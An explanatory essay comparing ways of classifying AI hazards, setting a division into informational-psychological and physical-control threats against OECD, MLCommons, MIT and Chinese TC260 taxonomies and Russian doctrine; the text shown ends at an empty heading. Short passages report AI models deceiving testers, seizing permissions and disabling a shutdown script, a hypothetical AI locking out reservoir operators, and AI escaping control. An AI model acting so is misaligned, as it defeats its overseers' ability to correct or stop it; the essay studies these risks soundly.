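# Classifying AI hazards as informational-psychological or physical-control threats, and what the division leaves out

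## What does it mean to divide AI hazards into informational-psychological and physical-control threats?

People who write about AI risk often sort hazards by how they cause harm. An informational-psychological hazard works by changing what people believe, feel or decide; the usual example is mass disinformation. A physical-control hazard works by directing or disrupting machines, weapons or infrastructure; the usual example is an AI system that seizes or mishandles a power grid. This division recurs across many schemes and has older roots in military writing, but it is not the name of any one official scheme. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) collects 74 documents that classify AI risks, with 1,725 risks between them, and its own synthesis has seven top-level headings.

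A city's drinking water could be subject to either kind of threat. In the informational-psychological case, the treatment plant is running as usual and the water is safe, but someone uses a language model, a program that generates text, to write thousands of messages claiming that the supply is poisoned. The messages are written in the voices of worried parents, nurses and plant workers, and residents believe them and stop drinking tap water. In the physical-control case, an AI system that helps run the plant lowers the chlorine dose, and water goes out with live bacteria in it. Residents drink it because nobody has told them anything is wrong.

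The rumour case is an informational-psychological hazard and the treatment case is a physical-control hazard. They differ in their channel, the route by which an AI system's output or action leads to harm. The rumour leads to harm by changing what residents believe, while the harm in the treatment case comes through a dosing pump and doesn't require anyone's beliefs to change. The two-channel division sorts AI hazards into these two kinds.

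Both cases are invented but plausible. In Mumbai, according to Free Press Journal's *'False & Misleading!'*, a viral message with a forged city logo claimed that the purification system had broken down and that unfiltered water would flow for three or four days. Panic followed, though the system was working normally. Water News Europe's *Fake news about water disaster in Norway* describes a fake article claiming that pollution in the river Nitelva was about to reach Oslo's taps. Oslo's supply has no contact with the Nitelva, and the laboratory quoted in the fake article does not offer the test in question. A person could write either hoax in an afternoon without AI, but a language model could produce a thousand more versions with little extra effort.

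Digital Watch's *NSA warns AI poses new risks for operational technology* lists water treatment among the sectors that increasingly use AI to automate processes. (Operational technology is the hardware and software that runs physical equipment.) In *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*, CISA (the US cybersecurity and infrastructure agency) and the Australian Signals Directorate (its Australian counterpart) name two dangers that closely fit the case of the treatment works. One is a process model that drifts, so that the software's picture of the plant slowly becomes inaccurate and a dose that was correct becomes wrong within months. The other is a bypassed safety process, which removes the check that would have caught the mistake.

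### Hazard, harm and risk

In everyday speech, people use "hazard", "risk" and "harm" interchangeably, which causes a good deal of confusion about AI. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) introduces a safety test for chatbots from MLCommons, a non-profit association that runs AI benchmarks. The paper distinguishes the three terms, using definitions it credits to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body. Harm is damage to people, property, institutions or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of an event with the severity of its consequences.

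If a spam filter catches every one of the poisoning messages, there was a hazard but no harm. If the messages get through, the harm might be a child with dysentery, a family that spends its rent on bottled water, or a month of fear. The risk beforehand depends on how many people would believe the messages and what they would drink instead, so the same hazard can pose a much greater risk in a city whose only alternative is a dirty river than in one with shops full of bottled water. Likewise, a wrong chlorine dose that an alarm catches inside the treatment plant is a hazard without harm, and the risk depends on how often the alarm fails and how many people live downstream. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), the OECD paper behind these definitions, gives the example of a chemical plant, where the risk of an explosion is greater if the plant stands in a densely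 populated area.

The OECD paper associates the word "hazard" with potential harm, but it formally defines an *AI hazard* more narrowly than MLCommons does. Its definition is "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of AI systems could plausibly lead to an AI incident, and an AI incident requires actual harm. A chatbot's willingness to write the poisoning messages is a hazard under the MLCommons wording, even before anyone has asked for one. The OECD wording requires something that has happened, such as a near miss, or a state of affairs that could plausibly end in harm. The gap is smaller than this suggests, because Perset and Aranda also count elements of a system's design, training and operating context as hazards. Still, the broader MLCommons sense suits a division by channel better, since a route to harm exists before it is used.

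The word "risk" also varies in meaning. Slattery and colleagues define an AI risk as the possibility of an unfortunate occurrence associated with developing or deploying AI. The definition omits probability and severity, and they acknowledge that their database does not capture either. Most of their 1,725 "risks" are therefore hazards in the MLCommons sense. Hazards are worth collecting, but the length of such a list, or the number of entries under one heading, does not measure danger.

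### Means, target and resulting harm

The labels "informational" and "physical" can describe the means a hazard uses, what it acts upon, or the damage that results. A hazard is often informational in one of these respects and physical in another.

In the rumour case, the means are messages and the target is what residents believe, so it is informational on both counts. But if residents give up safe tap water and drink river water instead, the damage is diarrhoea, dehydration and perhaps death. Slattery and colleagues allow for this in their entry on false or misleading information, noting that people who act on false beliefs can suffer "physical, emotional, or material harms".

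A truthful, well-meant campaign in Bangladesh is evidence that a message about water can have this effect. After arsenic was discovered in the country's groundwater, the government and its partners set out in 1999 to test about five million tubewells, the shallow wells that many families had at home. Testers painted 1.4 million contaminated wells red and 3.5 million safe ones green, and urged households to stop using the red ones. About a fifth of the population switched to other sources. But the shallow wells, apart from the arsenic, gave water almost free of faecal bacteria. The alternatives were ponds and rivers, which had more of these bacteria, or deeper wells further away, which meant storing water at home, where hands and cups could contaminate it.

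Buchmann, Field and colleagues (2019), in *Throwing the Baby out with the Drinking Water*, measured child mortality before and after a campaign that warned households about arsenic in their wells. Arsenic levels vary sharply over short distances, so which families in a village have a contaminated well is close to random. The researchers therefore compared households in the same villages that did and did not have a reason to switch, using records of 12,277 children. Before the campaign, child mortality in the two groups was almost identical. Afterwards it was 46% higher in the households with contaminated wells. Mortality rose sharply where there were no deep wells within 400 metres, but not measurably where they were plentiful. The same warning had very different consequences depending on what else people could drink, which illustrates the difference between hazard and risk.

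How far does this carry over to the rumour case? It establishes that changing people's minds about a water source can kill, with no one touching a pump or a pipe. It does not tell us how many people an anonymous false message would move. The Bangladeshi campaign had a government behind it, testers in the villages and paint on the wells, and a hoax has none of those. On the other hand, a false alarm about clean water brings no benefit to set against the illness, whereas people who left a red well did at least stop drinking arsenic. (Whether the campaign did more harm than good overall is a separate dispute, which turns on how deadly the arsenic was, and studies disagree about that.)

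"What is acted upon" may also have two answers, an immediate target and a final one. Raman, AlShebli and colleagues (2020), in *How weaponizing disinformation can bring down a city's power grid*, modelled an attacker who sends electricity customers fake discount notices so that they shift their consumption into the hours of peak demand. In the test case, Greater London, enough customers doing this at once could black out the city if the grid was already heavily loaded. The notices act on customers, whose electricity use then affects the grid. *Protecting infrastructure performance from disinformation attacks* calls people in this position "human intermediaries" and compares such attacks with a better-studied kind, in which the adversary injects false data into the infrastructure's own systems.

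The two kinds of threat differ in whether the information first reaches a person, who may or may not believe it, or a machine, which carries it out. If "informational" meant "made of information", nearly everything an AI system does would qualify, and the division would no longer separate the two kinds. A forged sensor reading at the treatment works is false information just as much as a forged message from the city, and the instruction that lowers the chlorine dose is only data until the pump acts on it.

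The mismatch can also go the other way. If the alarm catches the wrong dose and no bad water leaves the plant, but newspapers report the incident and residents distrust their taps for a year, then software acted on equipment and the damage was psychological. The table compares the cases.

| Case | Means | Acts first on | Resulting harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rumour case | Persuasive messages | Residents' beliefs | Illness, fear, expense |
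| Treatment case | Commands to equipment | Dosing pump | Illness |
| Treatment fault caught in time, then publicised | Commands to equipment | Dosing pump | Fear, lost trust |
| Arsenic campaign (Buchmann and colleagues) | True warnings | Households' beliefs | Child deaths |
| Fake discounts (Raman and colleagues) | False notices | Customers' decisions | Blackout |

The two-channel division makes sense as a description of the third column, but it is a poor guide to the fourth. The label "informational" identifies a hazard's channel, and a hazard with that label can still cause physical injury.

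Sorting hazards by harm produces different groups. The OECD definition of an AI incident has four headings: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. Perset and Aranda count psychological harm as harm to health, so a broken leg and a mental breakdown fall under the same heading. They put disinformation under rights. The rumour case would therefore fall under rights because of the messages, and both it and the treatment case would fall under health because of the dysentery.

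### What a taxonomy is for

A taxonomy sorts hazards or risks into named categories by a stated rule. The choice of rule matters because organisations use the resulting lists to make decisions.

People use hazard classifications partly to look for hazards they might otherwise miss. Slattery and colleagues recommend their 24 subdomains of AI risk as a checklist for design reviews. Their findings show why one is needed, since existing frameworks covered only eight of the 24 on average. If a water utility's checklist lists only equipment faults, it won't prompt reviewers to ask what happens if customers stop trusting the tap water.

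How a hazard is classified also affects who is responsible for it. Dosing faults go to the plant's engineers, while a poisoning rumour goes to the press office, the health department or the platform that carried it. Sorting by cause instead of channel can change who is responsible. Alongside their list of domains, Slattery and colleagues built a taxonomy of causes, which classifies risks by whether a human or an AI system caused them, whether they were intentional, and whether they arose before or after deployment. They suggest that regulators might address human-caused risks with training requirements and AI-caused ones with technical standards. Under this taxonomy, the rumour case is human misuse. The treatment case is AI error if the software drifted but human misuse if a saboteur gave the order, so different people should have prevented it even though the channel is the same.

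The MLCommons test sends a chatbot 1,000 prompts for each of 12 hazard categories, which fall into physical, nonphysical and contextual groups, and turns the results into a grade from Poor to Excellent. Disinformation is not one of the 12, so a chatbot could earn a high grade without being deliberately tested on whether it would write the poisoning messages. The grade is also not an estimate of risk, because it covers what a chatbot will write but not who reads it or what they do next. Ghosh and colleagues state that the taxonomy applies to hazardous content in a system's responses and "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm".

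Finally, categories determine which limits apply. In the MLCommons scheme, the physical and nonphysical groups apply to every system as a minimum, but whoever applies the standard may switch off a contextual category, such as sexual content, that does not suit the product. The OECD definition of a *serious* AI incident sets a separate threshold for each type of harm. Disruption to critical infrastructure must be both serious and irreversible, so a fault that shuts the treatment works for a day and makes nobody ill would not qualify, but a rumour that put one resident in a coma would qualify as harm to health.

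An organisation can avoid some of this by not assigning each event to a single category. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started from 88 candidate criteria and kept 29, seven of them mandatory, including the harm done, the sector, the people affected and the AI system's task. On a form like that, the two water cases could have the same entry for harm but different entries for the task.

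## Where did the division come from?

Russian military writers have divided information warfare into a psychological half and a technical half since the 1990s, according to *Electrons, Underwater Cables, Satellites, and Creative Thought* (Thomas, 2019). Vladimir Kvachkov, a former officer of Russian military intelligence, defined the two halves in a 2004 textbook, which Giles translates for NATO personnel in *Handbook of Russian Information Warfare* (2016). Information-psychological warfare targets soldiers and the wider population, while information-technical warfare targets the technical systems that receive, collect, process and transmit information. Kvachkov's wording has some authority because Russian military instructors reportedly base training materials on his theories.

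Kvachkov classifies operations by their target, whatever the means. A leaflet, a television broadcast and a text message to a soldier's phone are all psychological, because each is aimed at whoever reads or watches it. Jamming a radar and hacking it are both technical. He also says that states wage the psychological kind permanently, as part of ordinary rivalry, and the technical kind during wars and armed conflicts. Giles qualifies this, saying that some operations of both kinds go on all the time, whatever the relations between the two sides.

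Giles warns Western readers against translating the technical half as "cyber". Russian writers mostly use the word for foreign ideas, so searching for it in Russian sources turns up descriptions of Western doctrine. Operations on computer networks also serve the psychological half. Hackers who break into a news site to post a false story attack a server in order to reach the site's readers.

In the Russian framework, as Giles describes it, information is the same sort of target whether it sits on a computer, in a newspaper or in somebody's head. Slipping corrupted data into a computer is conceptually no different from planting a false story in the press. These theorists see misleading a person and misleading a machine as two branches of one activity, whereas the two-channel division treats them as different kinds of thing.

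Most of the Russian texts claim to describe what foreign powers do to Russia. Giles cautions that they sometimes record what Russians believe about Western practice, and Thomas remarks that Western readers would recognise these lists as what Russia does to them. The terms also appear in official documents. Russia's 2000 Military Doctrine, quoted in *No Water's Edge* (Wilde and Sherman, 2023), lists "information-technical, information-psychological" operations among the main external threats. Valery Gerasimov, the chief of the General Staff, was still using both terms in 2018.

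### The American version

American planners divided the "information environment", meaning the people, organisations and systems that handle information, into three dimensions (physical, informational and cognitive). Roughly, these are the equipment and the people who use it, the data and how it moves, and what goes on in people's minds. The GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, was still giving this as the Defense Department's definition in 2022.

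These three dimensions describe a setting, whereas Kvachkov's pair lists kinds of attack. A single text message involves all three dimensions: the phone and mast that carry it, the words, and a reader who believes them or doesn't. "Physical" also has a narrower meaning here than in most writing about AI. It refers to the equipment that carries information, so in the case of a pump that doses chlorine, it would cover only the computer that controls the pump.

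Joint doctrine, the guidance that all the US armed services share, no longer uses the three-part wording. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024), a publication called JP 3-04 has superseded the older JP 3-13. The Joint Staff issued JP 3-04 in September 2022 without releasing it to the public, according to DefenseScoop's *DOD publishes revised doctrine on information*, so outsiders know its wording from documents that quote it, such as the U.S. Army's *ADP 3-13* (2023). JP 3-04 replaces the three dimensions of the information environment with a collection of factors, from the cultural and psychological to the technical and physical, that shape what "humans and automated systems" make of information and do with it. The Army has dropped the "information environment" from its own model and describes the setting of an operation through human, information and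 physical dimensions. Davitch (2026), in *Building the Mental Golden Dome*, still treats JP 3-04 as the joint doctrine on information.

The phrase "humans and automated systems" brings the American definition closer to the Russian view. The Army describes information as data to which a receiver assigns meaning, and the receiver can be a person or a machine. An automated system can also count as a "relevant actor", a term one might expect to cover only people and groups.

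Some American officials had found that separating the two kinds of work caused problems. The Congressional Research Service reports concerns that the split between information operations and cyberspace operations hindered coordination between closely related forces. It also reports that the Army and the Air Force have been moving parts of their cyber commands into information warfare commands. Davitch, an Air Force colonel who teaches at the National Defense University, argues that joint doctrine defines the protection of troops mainly in physical terms and so has no detailed framework for protecting them from hostile influence. Both sources describe a task that falls between two categories, so that nobody takes full charge of it. Neither measures the damage, and Davitch is arguing for a programme of his own design.

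### How the idea entered writing on AI

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) divides possible misuses of AI into three domains. Digital security covers AI-assisted hacking and phishing. Physical security covers attacks with drones and other machines, including attacks that make self-driving cars crash. Political security covers surveillance, targeted propaganda and faked video. The paper's 26 authors came from universities, think tanks, a digital rights group, a security company and the AI developer OpenAI.

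These domains resemble the military categories, but resemblance is weak evidence of borrowing, and the domains are based on a different rule. Brundage and colleagues classify an attack by the kind of security it threatens. A phishing email works by deceiving its reader, so classifying by channel would group it with propaganda, but they put it under digital security because the attacker wants a password. They put surveillance under political security, although it can work without changing anyone's mind.

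The Russian influence is easier to trace in Bazarkina and Pashentsev's *Artificial Intelligence and New Threats to International Psychological Security* (2019). The paper starts from Russian work on "psychological security", the protection of people and societies from harmful psychological influence, and extends the idea to relations between states. It then offers several ways to classify malicious uses of AI, none of which separates persuasion from physical attack: how close a use is to being practical, what territory it covers, how much damage it does, how fast it spreads, and whether it is open or hidden.

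Bazarkina and Pashentsev's examples include both kinds of threat. One, taken from a 2018 report by Brundage and colleagues, is terrorists turning commercial drones or autonomous vehicles into weapons. The report classes this as a threat to physical security. Bazarkina and Pashentsev add that a series of such disasters, especially with celebrities among the victims, could cause a media storm and so damage psychological security. They treat the seizure of a city's transport control system in the same way, since the casualties would cause panic and make further attacks easier. On this reasoning, a physical attack becomes a psychological threat because of what people feel afterwards, which seems to apply to almost any serious attack.

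Pashentsev has since used a three-level classification, which he summarises in the Russian International Affairs Council's *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security*.

1. At the first level, people spread a deliberately distorted picture of AI, and AI itself plays no direct part. His example is horror stories in which robots soon force everyone out of work. Inflated hopes count as well, because they can end in a market crash.
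2. At the second level, people use AI maliciously but an attack on public consciousness is not their main goal. Examples are the misuse of drones and cyberattacks on vulnerable infrastructure.
3. At the third level, people use AI mainly to cause psychological damage. A case from the 2019 article would fit here: a fake video in which Israel's prime minister discusses plans to take over the Al-Aqsa mosque.

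The levels depend on the attacker's purpose. According to Pashentsev, a terrorist drone attack belongs to the second level even if it causes panic, but rises to the third if the terrorists back it with a broad information campaign. Terrorists usually want to frighten people, though, so a rule based on purpose might already put a drone attack on a crowd at the third level, even without a campaign.

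Pashentsev puts the third level highest because an attacker with reliable psychological control over an enemy would need the other two only as support. He does not order the levels by severity, and he accepts that threats at the first two could be catastrophic, mentioning a third world war. His ranking depends on a conjecture about how complete psychological control could become, and a reader who doubts it has little reason to accept the ranking.

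### What changed on the way

The technical half of Kvachkov's division covers attacks on systems that handle information. Writers on AI who contrast disinformation with attacks on the power grid replace that half with attacks on physical machinery, which leaves no clear place for attacks on software.

Suppose an AI system breaks into a hospital's computers and wipes the patient records. For Kvachkov this attack is plainly information-technical. Brundage and colleagues have a digital heading for it, and China's AI safety framework has one for cyberspace risks. But the attack is hard to place in a division between changing minds and controlling machines, because the attacker has persuaded nobody and moved no equipment, though patients may well suffer. One could call the records system infrastructure and file the case under physical control, but then the word "physical" would no longer distinguish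 anything.

The table applies each rule to the wiped records and two other cases.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Fake video of a leader | Hijacked self-driving car | Wiped patient records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kvachkov, quoted by Giles | Target | Psychological | Technical, through its software | Technical |
| Brundage and colleagues | Kind of security | Political | Physical | Digital |
| Pashentsev's three levels | Main purpose | Third level | Second level | Second level |
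| Two-channel division | Channel | Informational-psychological | Physical-control | No clear place |

The contrast with Russian usage isn't perfectly sharp, because Russian theorists also had physical damage in mind. A 2011 document from Russia's Defence Ministry, which Thomas summarises, defines information war partly as damage to information systems and to "critically important structures". Thomas counts precision weapons, satellites and radars on the technical side because they depend on digital components. He also cites two Russian authors who wrote in 2015 that an opponent could cause accidents through computer networks alone. But the Russian theorists saw physical damage as the result of an attack on an information system, a step that the AI version tends to skip.

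The military scheme also assumes an enemy, because a target is something that somebody aims at. Pashentsev's levels likewise require an attacker with a purpose. But AI hazards include malfunctions. When the treatment plant's software drifts, there is no attacker, so neither Kvachkov's rule nor Pashentsev's can classify the result. The newer version has the advantage that it can classify malfunctions, because it sorts by channel, but it gives the drifting software and a saboteur the same label.

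### Who decides what counts as an information threat?

Russian officials use "information security" to mean much more than protecting networks and data. Wilde and Sherman read the term as also covering the regime's survival and the state's control over public opinion, so that unwelcome news can breach security just as a stolen password can. Russia's 2016 Information Security Doctrine confirms that the term is broad. It describes foreign intelligence services using "information and psychological tools" to destabilise other countries, and names religious, ethnic and human rights organisations among the participants. That description could cover a group that documents police violence, even if everything it says is true.

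Military theorists in the region have defined the category just as broadly. Thomas summarises a 2014 article in which three Belarusian authors list the methods of "information-psychological confrontation". The list includes misinformation, mobilising protests and strikes, and cultivating a negative attitude to a country's cultural legacy.

Wilde and Sherman connect this outlook with what the Russian state did at home. Large protests followed the elections of 2011 and 2012, and Vladimir Putin said that the US secretary of state had given the opposition its signal. Around that time the government began to restrict the internet, including through a law that weakened bloggers' anonymity. Leaked documents later showed the state media regulator compiling dossiers on critics for the security services. The category let officials treat domestic criticism as a matter of defence, but it can't fully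 explain these measures, because a government can silence its critics without a theory of information warfare.

Pashentsev's first level has the same difficulty. He coordinated the International Center for Social and Political Studies and Consulting's 2024 report on BRICS, a group of states including Brazil, Russia, India and China. The report, *Malicious Use of AI and Challenges to Psychological Security of BRICS Countries*, cites a survey in which 52% of Americans felt more concerned than excited about AI. Pashentsev presents such attitudes as favourable conditions for first-level threats. Yet he also expects unemployment caused by AI to become a possible source of political instability in the medium term. If a trade union warns of mass job losses, somebody has to decide whether it is spreading one of his horror stories or repeating his own forecast.

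Pashentsev makes a serious case for a broad category, arguing that researchers who study deepfakes, bots and predictive analytics separately miss their combined effect. A forged notice about the water supply, a network of fake accounts that spreads it and a cyberattack that takes down the utility's website could together cause a panic that none would cause alone. The American worries about separate commands support this case. Russian officers also have history in mind. Wilde and Sherman quote a former Kremlin adviser who judged that the military believed it had lost the information war to the Chechen resistance in the 1990s. They think Moscow's wider fear of Western information campaigns is "profoundly misguided" but accept that it is genuine.

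The argument from combined effects supports studying these things together, but neither it nor a definition by channel gives a basis for deciding which of them a government should suppress. A hoax changes what people believe, but so do a true report that the tap water is contaminated, an investigation into corruption, and a call to strike. The word "hazard" adds only the condition that harm must be possible, and a government can count its own loss of power as harm.

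## How do current AI risk taxonomies draw the line?

China's national AI safety framework began with separate headings for "cognitive" and "real-world" risks, so it came closer than other major schemes to the division between informational-psychological and physical-control threats. Most taxonomies sort risks by something else, such as who caused them, what harm results or what a chatbot wrote. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) describes further variations. NIST, the US standards agency, organises its framework around four tasks (govern, map, measure and manage), and some AI companies classify risks by what their models can do.

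The first edition of the Chinese scheme is TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). TC260 is the national standards committee for cybersecurity. It separates inherent risks, which come from flaws in the technology, from application risks, which come from how people use it. A model's tendency to invent facts is an inherent risk. Application risks have four classes:

- **Cyberspace risks** include false or harmful content, confusion about whether something came from an AI, leaks of confidential data that staff type into a chatbot, AI-assisted cyberattacks, and security flaws that spread when developers reuse a model.
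- **Real-world risks** include AI failures in sectors such as energy, traffic, finance and medicine, help with ordinary crime, and help with weapons.
- **Cognitive risks** include "information cocoons", where personalised services keep showing people more of what they already like, and "cognitive warfare", such as campaigns of fake news and social media bots.
- **Ethical risks** include discrimination, upheaval in the traditional social order, and AI that escapes human control.

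TC260 gives no rule for choosing between these classes. Cyberspace, the real world and the mind are roughly places where something can happen, while "ethical" describes a kind of concern. A hazard can also start in one place and do damage in another, so some hazards appear twice.

TC260 puts cyberattacks in its cyberspace class because AI makes it easier to find software flaws, crack passwords and write phishing emails. It also puts them in its real-world class, where it lists the design of "cyber weapons" alongside nuclear, biological and chemical ones. Both entries mention finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The committee may have meant ordinary hacking in the first and threats to national security in the second, but it doesn't define the boundary between them.

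Classifying false content raises a similar problem. It counts as a cyberspace risk when AI-generated material spreads false information, and as a cognitive risk when someone makes and spreads fake news as part of cognitive warfare. The difference seems to be whether the content is part of a campaign. A hoax about poisoned tap water could belong to either class, and the people responding to it may not know for weeks whether a foreign government or a teenager wrote it.

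Version 1.0 classifies loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system, as an ethical risk. TC260 imagines a future AI that acquires outside resources, copies itself, becomes self-aware and tries to seize control from humans. "Ethical" is an odd label for this, since the consequences could be as physical as those of any weapon. "Loss of control" also appears under real-world risks, with a more modest meaning. There it is one of several failures that misuse or an outside attack can cause in an AI system used in a sector such as energy or traffic.

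### Does it matter if a hazard appears twice?

Repeating a hazard in a checklist is a smaller fault than omitting it, because a reader who sees cyberattacks listed under two headings loses a minute, but one who never sees them may be unprepared.

But TC260 also attaches different countermeasures to each class. The cyberspace class has only two, which are to protect a running model from interference and to make sure that it handles personal and other important data lawfully. Neither would do much about a criminal who uses an intact model to write malicious code. The real-world class has more relevant advice, which is to remove features that people might abuse and to trace what systems are ultimately used for. The measures that address false content most directly, including better technology for testing AI-generated material, are in the cognitive class. A company that looked up either hazard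 only under cyberspace would miss the more useful advice.

### What changed in the later Chinese versions?

Version 2.0, released in September 2025, added a third top-level class called derivative risks, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*, a summary from a European project that follows Chinese standards. Derivative risks are the wider effects of large-scale AI use, including job losses, pressure on energy supplies, amplified bias and threats to education. Some risks that version 1.0 had called ethical therefore moved out of the application class.

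The new version also introduced five grades of risk, from low to extremely serious. The grade depends on what an AI system is used for, how capable it is and how widely people use it. Two hazards in the same class can now have different grades, which addresses a weakness of any scheme that sorts only by kind. A language model that drafts a water company's newsletters and one that answers a whole country's medical questions can both spread false information, but the second would presumably get a higher grade.

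Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, count nearly thirty risks in version 2.0. They find more attention to catastrophic ones, including a warning about "loss of control over knowledge and capabilities" of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons. Here "loss of control" refers to information, because the concern is that extremists could get dangerous knowledge through an AI system. This is a third meaning of the phrase, which in Chinese policy documents could also refer to a malfunctioning traffic system or an AI that tries to take over the world.

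Version 2.0 also covers control over AI systems themselves. Sheehan and Singer report that a new appendix on trustworthy AI puts this subject first and calls for people to keep the final decision at critical stages. The suggested countermeasures include circuit breakers and "one-click control" for extreme situations. The framework isn't binding, but its categories can influence binding documents. Within four months of version 1.0, the committee had drafted a plan of the technical standards needed to implement it. Some of those standards, on labelling AI-generated content, have since taken effect.

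TC260 published the current version, *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, in September 2026. The framework keeps the three top-level classes, but the application class begins with two new headings. One covers agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks using software tools. The other covers embodied AI, which means systems with a physical body, such as robots and self-driving vehicles. A third heading covers AI's impact on cybersecurity.

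The headings for agents and embodied AI group hazards by the kind of system involved, so they include hazards from both channels. Under embodied AI, TC260 lists robots that injure people because of a faulty decision or a hardware failure, as well as robots that manipulate people or that people become emotionally dependent on. A care robot that drops a patient therefore belongs under the same heading as one that persuades a patient to change their will. This grouping may suit the manufacturer, who has to make one robot safe in both respects, but it is less helpful for comparing the manipulative robot with a chatbot that does the same thing.

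Wen Yuheng, an associate professor at China University of Political Science and Law, explains the reason for the new headings in CCTV News' *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026). In the internet age, he says, people mostly projected behaviour and information from the physical world into a virtual one. Agents have reversed the direction, because what they do online now affects the physical world. If he is right, more and more hazards will cross the old line between cyberspace and the real world. The preface to version 3.0 makes the same point about security risks.

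Version 3.0 deals with loss of control in several places, and more sensibly than version 1.0 did. TC260's inherent risks include models that take system permissions without authorisation, deceive their testers or refuse a user's instructions. One example is a model that disabled a shutdown script to continue its task. The application risks include agents that launch a cyberattack while pursuing a legitimate goal, and the derivative risks include AI that escapes human control altogether. These could be successive stages of one pathway (the ordered chain of events from a hazard to a harm), and each stage calls for a different response. For example, a developer can test whether a model disables shutdown scripts long before any AI has escaped human control.

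### Sorting what a chatbot writes

AILuminate, the MLCommons chatbot safety test described earlier, sorts hazards into physical, nonphysical and contextual groups. A hazard is physical if a chatbot's response could lead to physical harm, including by encouraging or enabling someone to do something dangerous. Nonphysical hazards are unlikely to cause physical harm but may lead to crime or other damage to people and society. Contextual hazards are harmful only in some settings.

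| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Physical | Violent crimes; sex-related crimes; child sexual exploitation; suicide and self-harm; indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Intellectual property; defamation; nonviolent crimes; hate; privacy |
| Contextual | Sexual content; specialised advice (elections, finance, health, law) |

MLCommons and the two-channel division use similar words but classify suicide differently. MLCommons puts it in the physical group because a body is injured. The two-channel division would call a chatbot that encourages someone to die by suicide an informational-psychological hazard, because the chatbot moves no equipment and any harm it does comes through that person's thoughts and decisions.

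Hacking is a nonviolent crime and therefore nonphysical, whatever the hacker is attacking. A response that explains how to break into a power station's control system would be nonphysical on this basis, even though a long blackout can kill people. (If the user made it clear that the purpose was terrorism, the response could count as enabling a violent crime, and then it would be physical after all.)

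Other categories don't fit their groups very well either. Ghosh and colleagues include arson and the illegal manufacture of firearms among the nonviolent crimes, though both can injure people. Sharing intimate images without consent is in the physical group because it is a sex-related crime, although nobody has to touch the victim. These mismatches probably arose because the twelve categories follow familiar names for crimes and other objectionable content, and the three groups were a rough way of arranging them afterwards.

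A good defence of this arrangement is that the groups hardly affect the result. The test judges responses, not actual harm. Each prompt has one assigned category, but a response can violate several categories, or a different one from the prompt's. The human annotators who judge sample responses only have to decide whether a response is unacceptable under any category, not which one. If a chatbot explains how to attack a power station, the answer is unacceptable whether the hazard is classed as physical or nonphysical.

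This defence works for judging responses, but not for choosing prompts. MLCommons told its suppliers to spread their prompts evenly over the twelve categories, so a hazard without a category, such as disinformation, has no prompts of its own. The nearest category to election disinformation is specialised advice, which includes advice about voting, but Ghosh and colleagues instruct annotators to check only whether a response contains advice and whether it has a disclaimer, not whether the advice is true. A chatbot could apparently pass after giving voters the wrong polling day, as long as it told them to confirm the date with an official source.

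Each test item is also a single prompt and response, so the test can detect a chatbot that answers a direct request for a suicide method but not one that gradually makes a lonely user more hopeless over several months. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this limit and leave longer conversations to later versions. Until then, a good grade for suicide and self-harm is evidence only of how a chatbot responds to single prompts.

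### Separating causes from effects

The MIT AI Risk Repository uses two taxonomies. Its causal taxonomy sorts each risk by who caused it, whether it was intentional and when it arose. Each question has three possible answers, including "other" for ambiguous risks. For the question of who caused the risk, "other" also covers risks that arise from people and AI systems interacting. Every risk gets exactly one answer to each question, which makes 27 possible combinations.

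A risk is "intentional" here if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, even without malice. For example, if an AI system managing a reservoir locks out its operators because they keep interrupting its work, and it expected this result, the risk is intentional. A lockout caused by a software error would be unintentional.

Slattery and colleagues classified 1,480 of their 1,725 risks in this way. Most of the others lacked enough information or were not risks, such as a heading about regulation with no explanation of how regulation could be dangerous. Of the classified risks, 42% were attributed to AI systems and 38% to humans. Intentional and unintentional risks each made up 35%. 13% arose before deployment and 62% after. These percentages describe only the risks that authors have written about.

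The other list, the domain taxonomy, sorts risks by subject. The team coded 1,506 of the 1,725 risks, or 87%, into seven domains:

1. Discrimination and toxicity
2. Privacy and security
3. Misinformation
4. Malicious actors and misuse
5. Human-computer interaction
6. Socioeconomic and environmental harm
7. AI system safety, failures and limitations

None of the seven domains is specifically for physical threats. The fourth covers deliberate cyberattacks and weapons, along with fraud and large-scale disinformation. The seventh includes machines that fail because their software is unreliable. Mass disinformation and an attack on a power grid, the usual examples of informational and physical threats, are therefore in the same domain, while a grid failure caused by unreliable software is in a different one.

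Slattery and colleagues say that the causal taxonomy captures what comes before a risk and the domain taxonomy captures the harms that follow, but the two overlap. The domain taxonomy puts false information under misinformation if an AI system produces it inadvertently, and under malicious actors if somebody spreads it as part of a disinformation campaign. A resident who stops drinking tap water because of the false information may be equally ill in both cases. Only the intent differs, and the causal taxonomy already records that.

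The problem is less serious because the domains can overlap, so a risk may belong to several of them. A harder problem is that the researchers have not tested whether people outside their team would classify the same risk the same way. They acknowledge that having two people do the extraction and coding independently would have reduced the chance of error. The broad pattern is probably reliable because it rests on well over a thousand entries, but the placement of any one borderline case is less certain.

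The repository's first search found 43 suitable documents. Experts have since suggested many more, and 31 of those had met the criteria by December 2025, bringing the total to 74. The live website, MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Risk Repository*, has the same domains and subdomains as the 2026 paper but swaps the numbers of two subdomains. Cyberattacks and weapons are 4.2 in the paper and 4.3 on the website, and fraud is the reverse, so it is safer to cite these two by name.

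### Sorting by the harm, or by the source of the trouble

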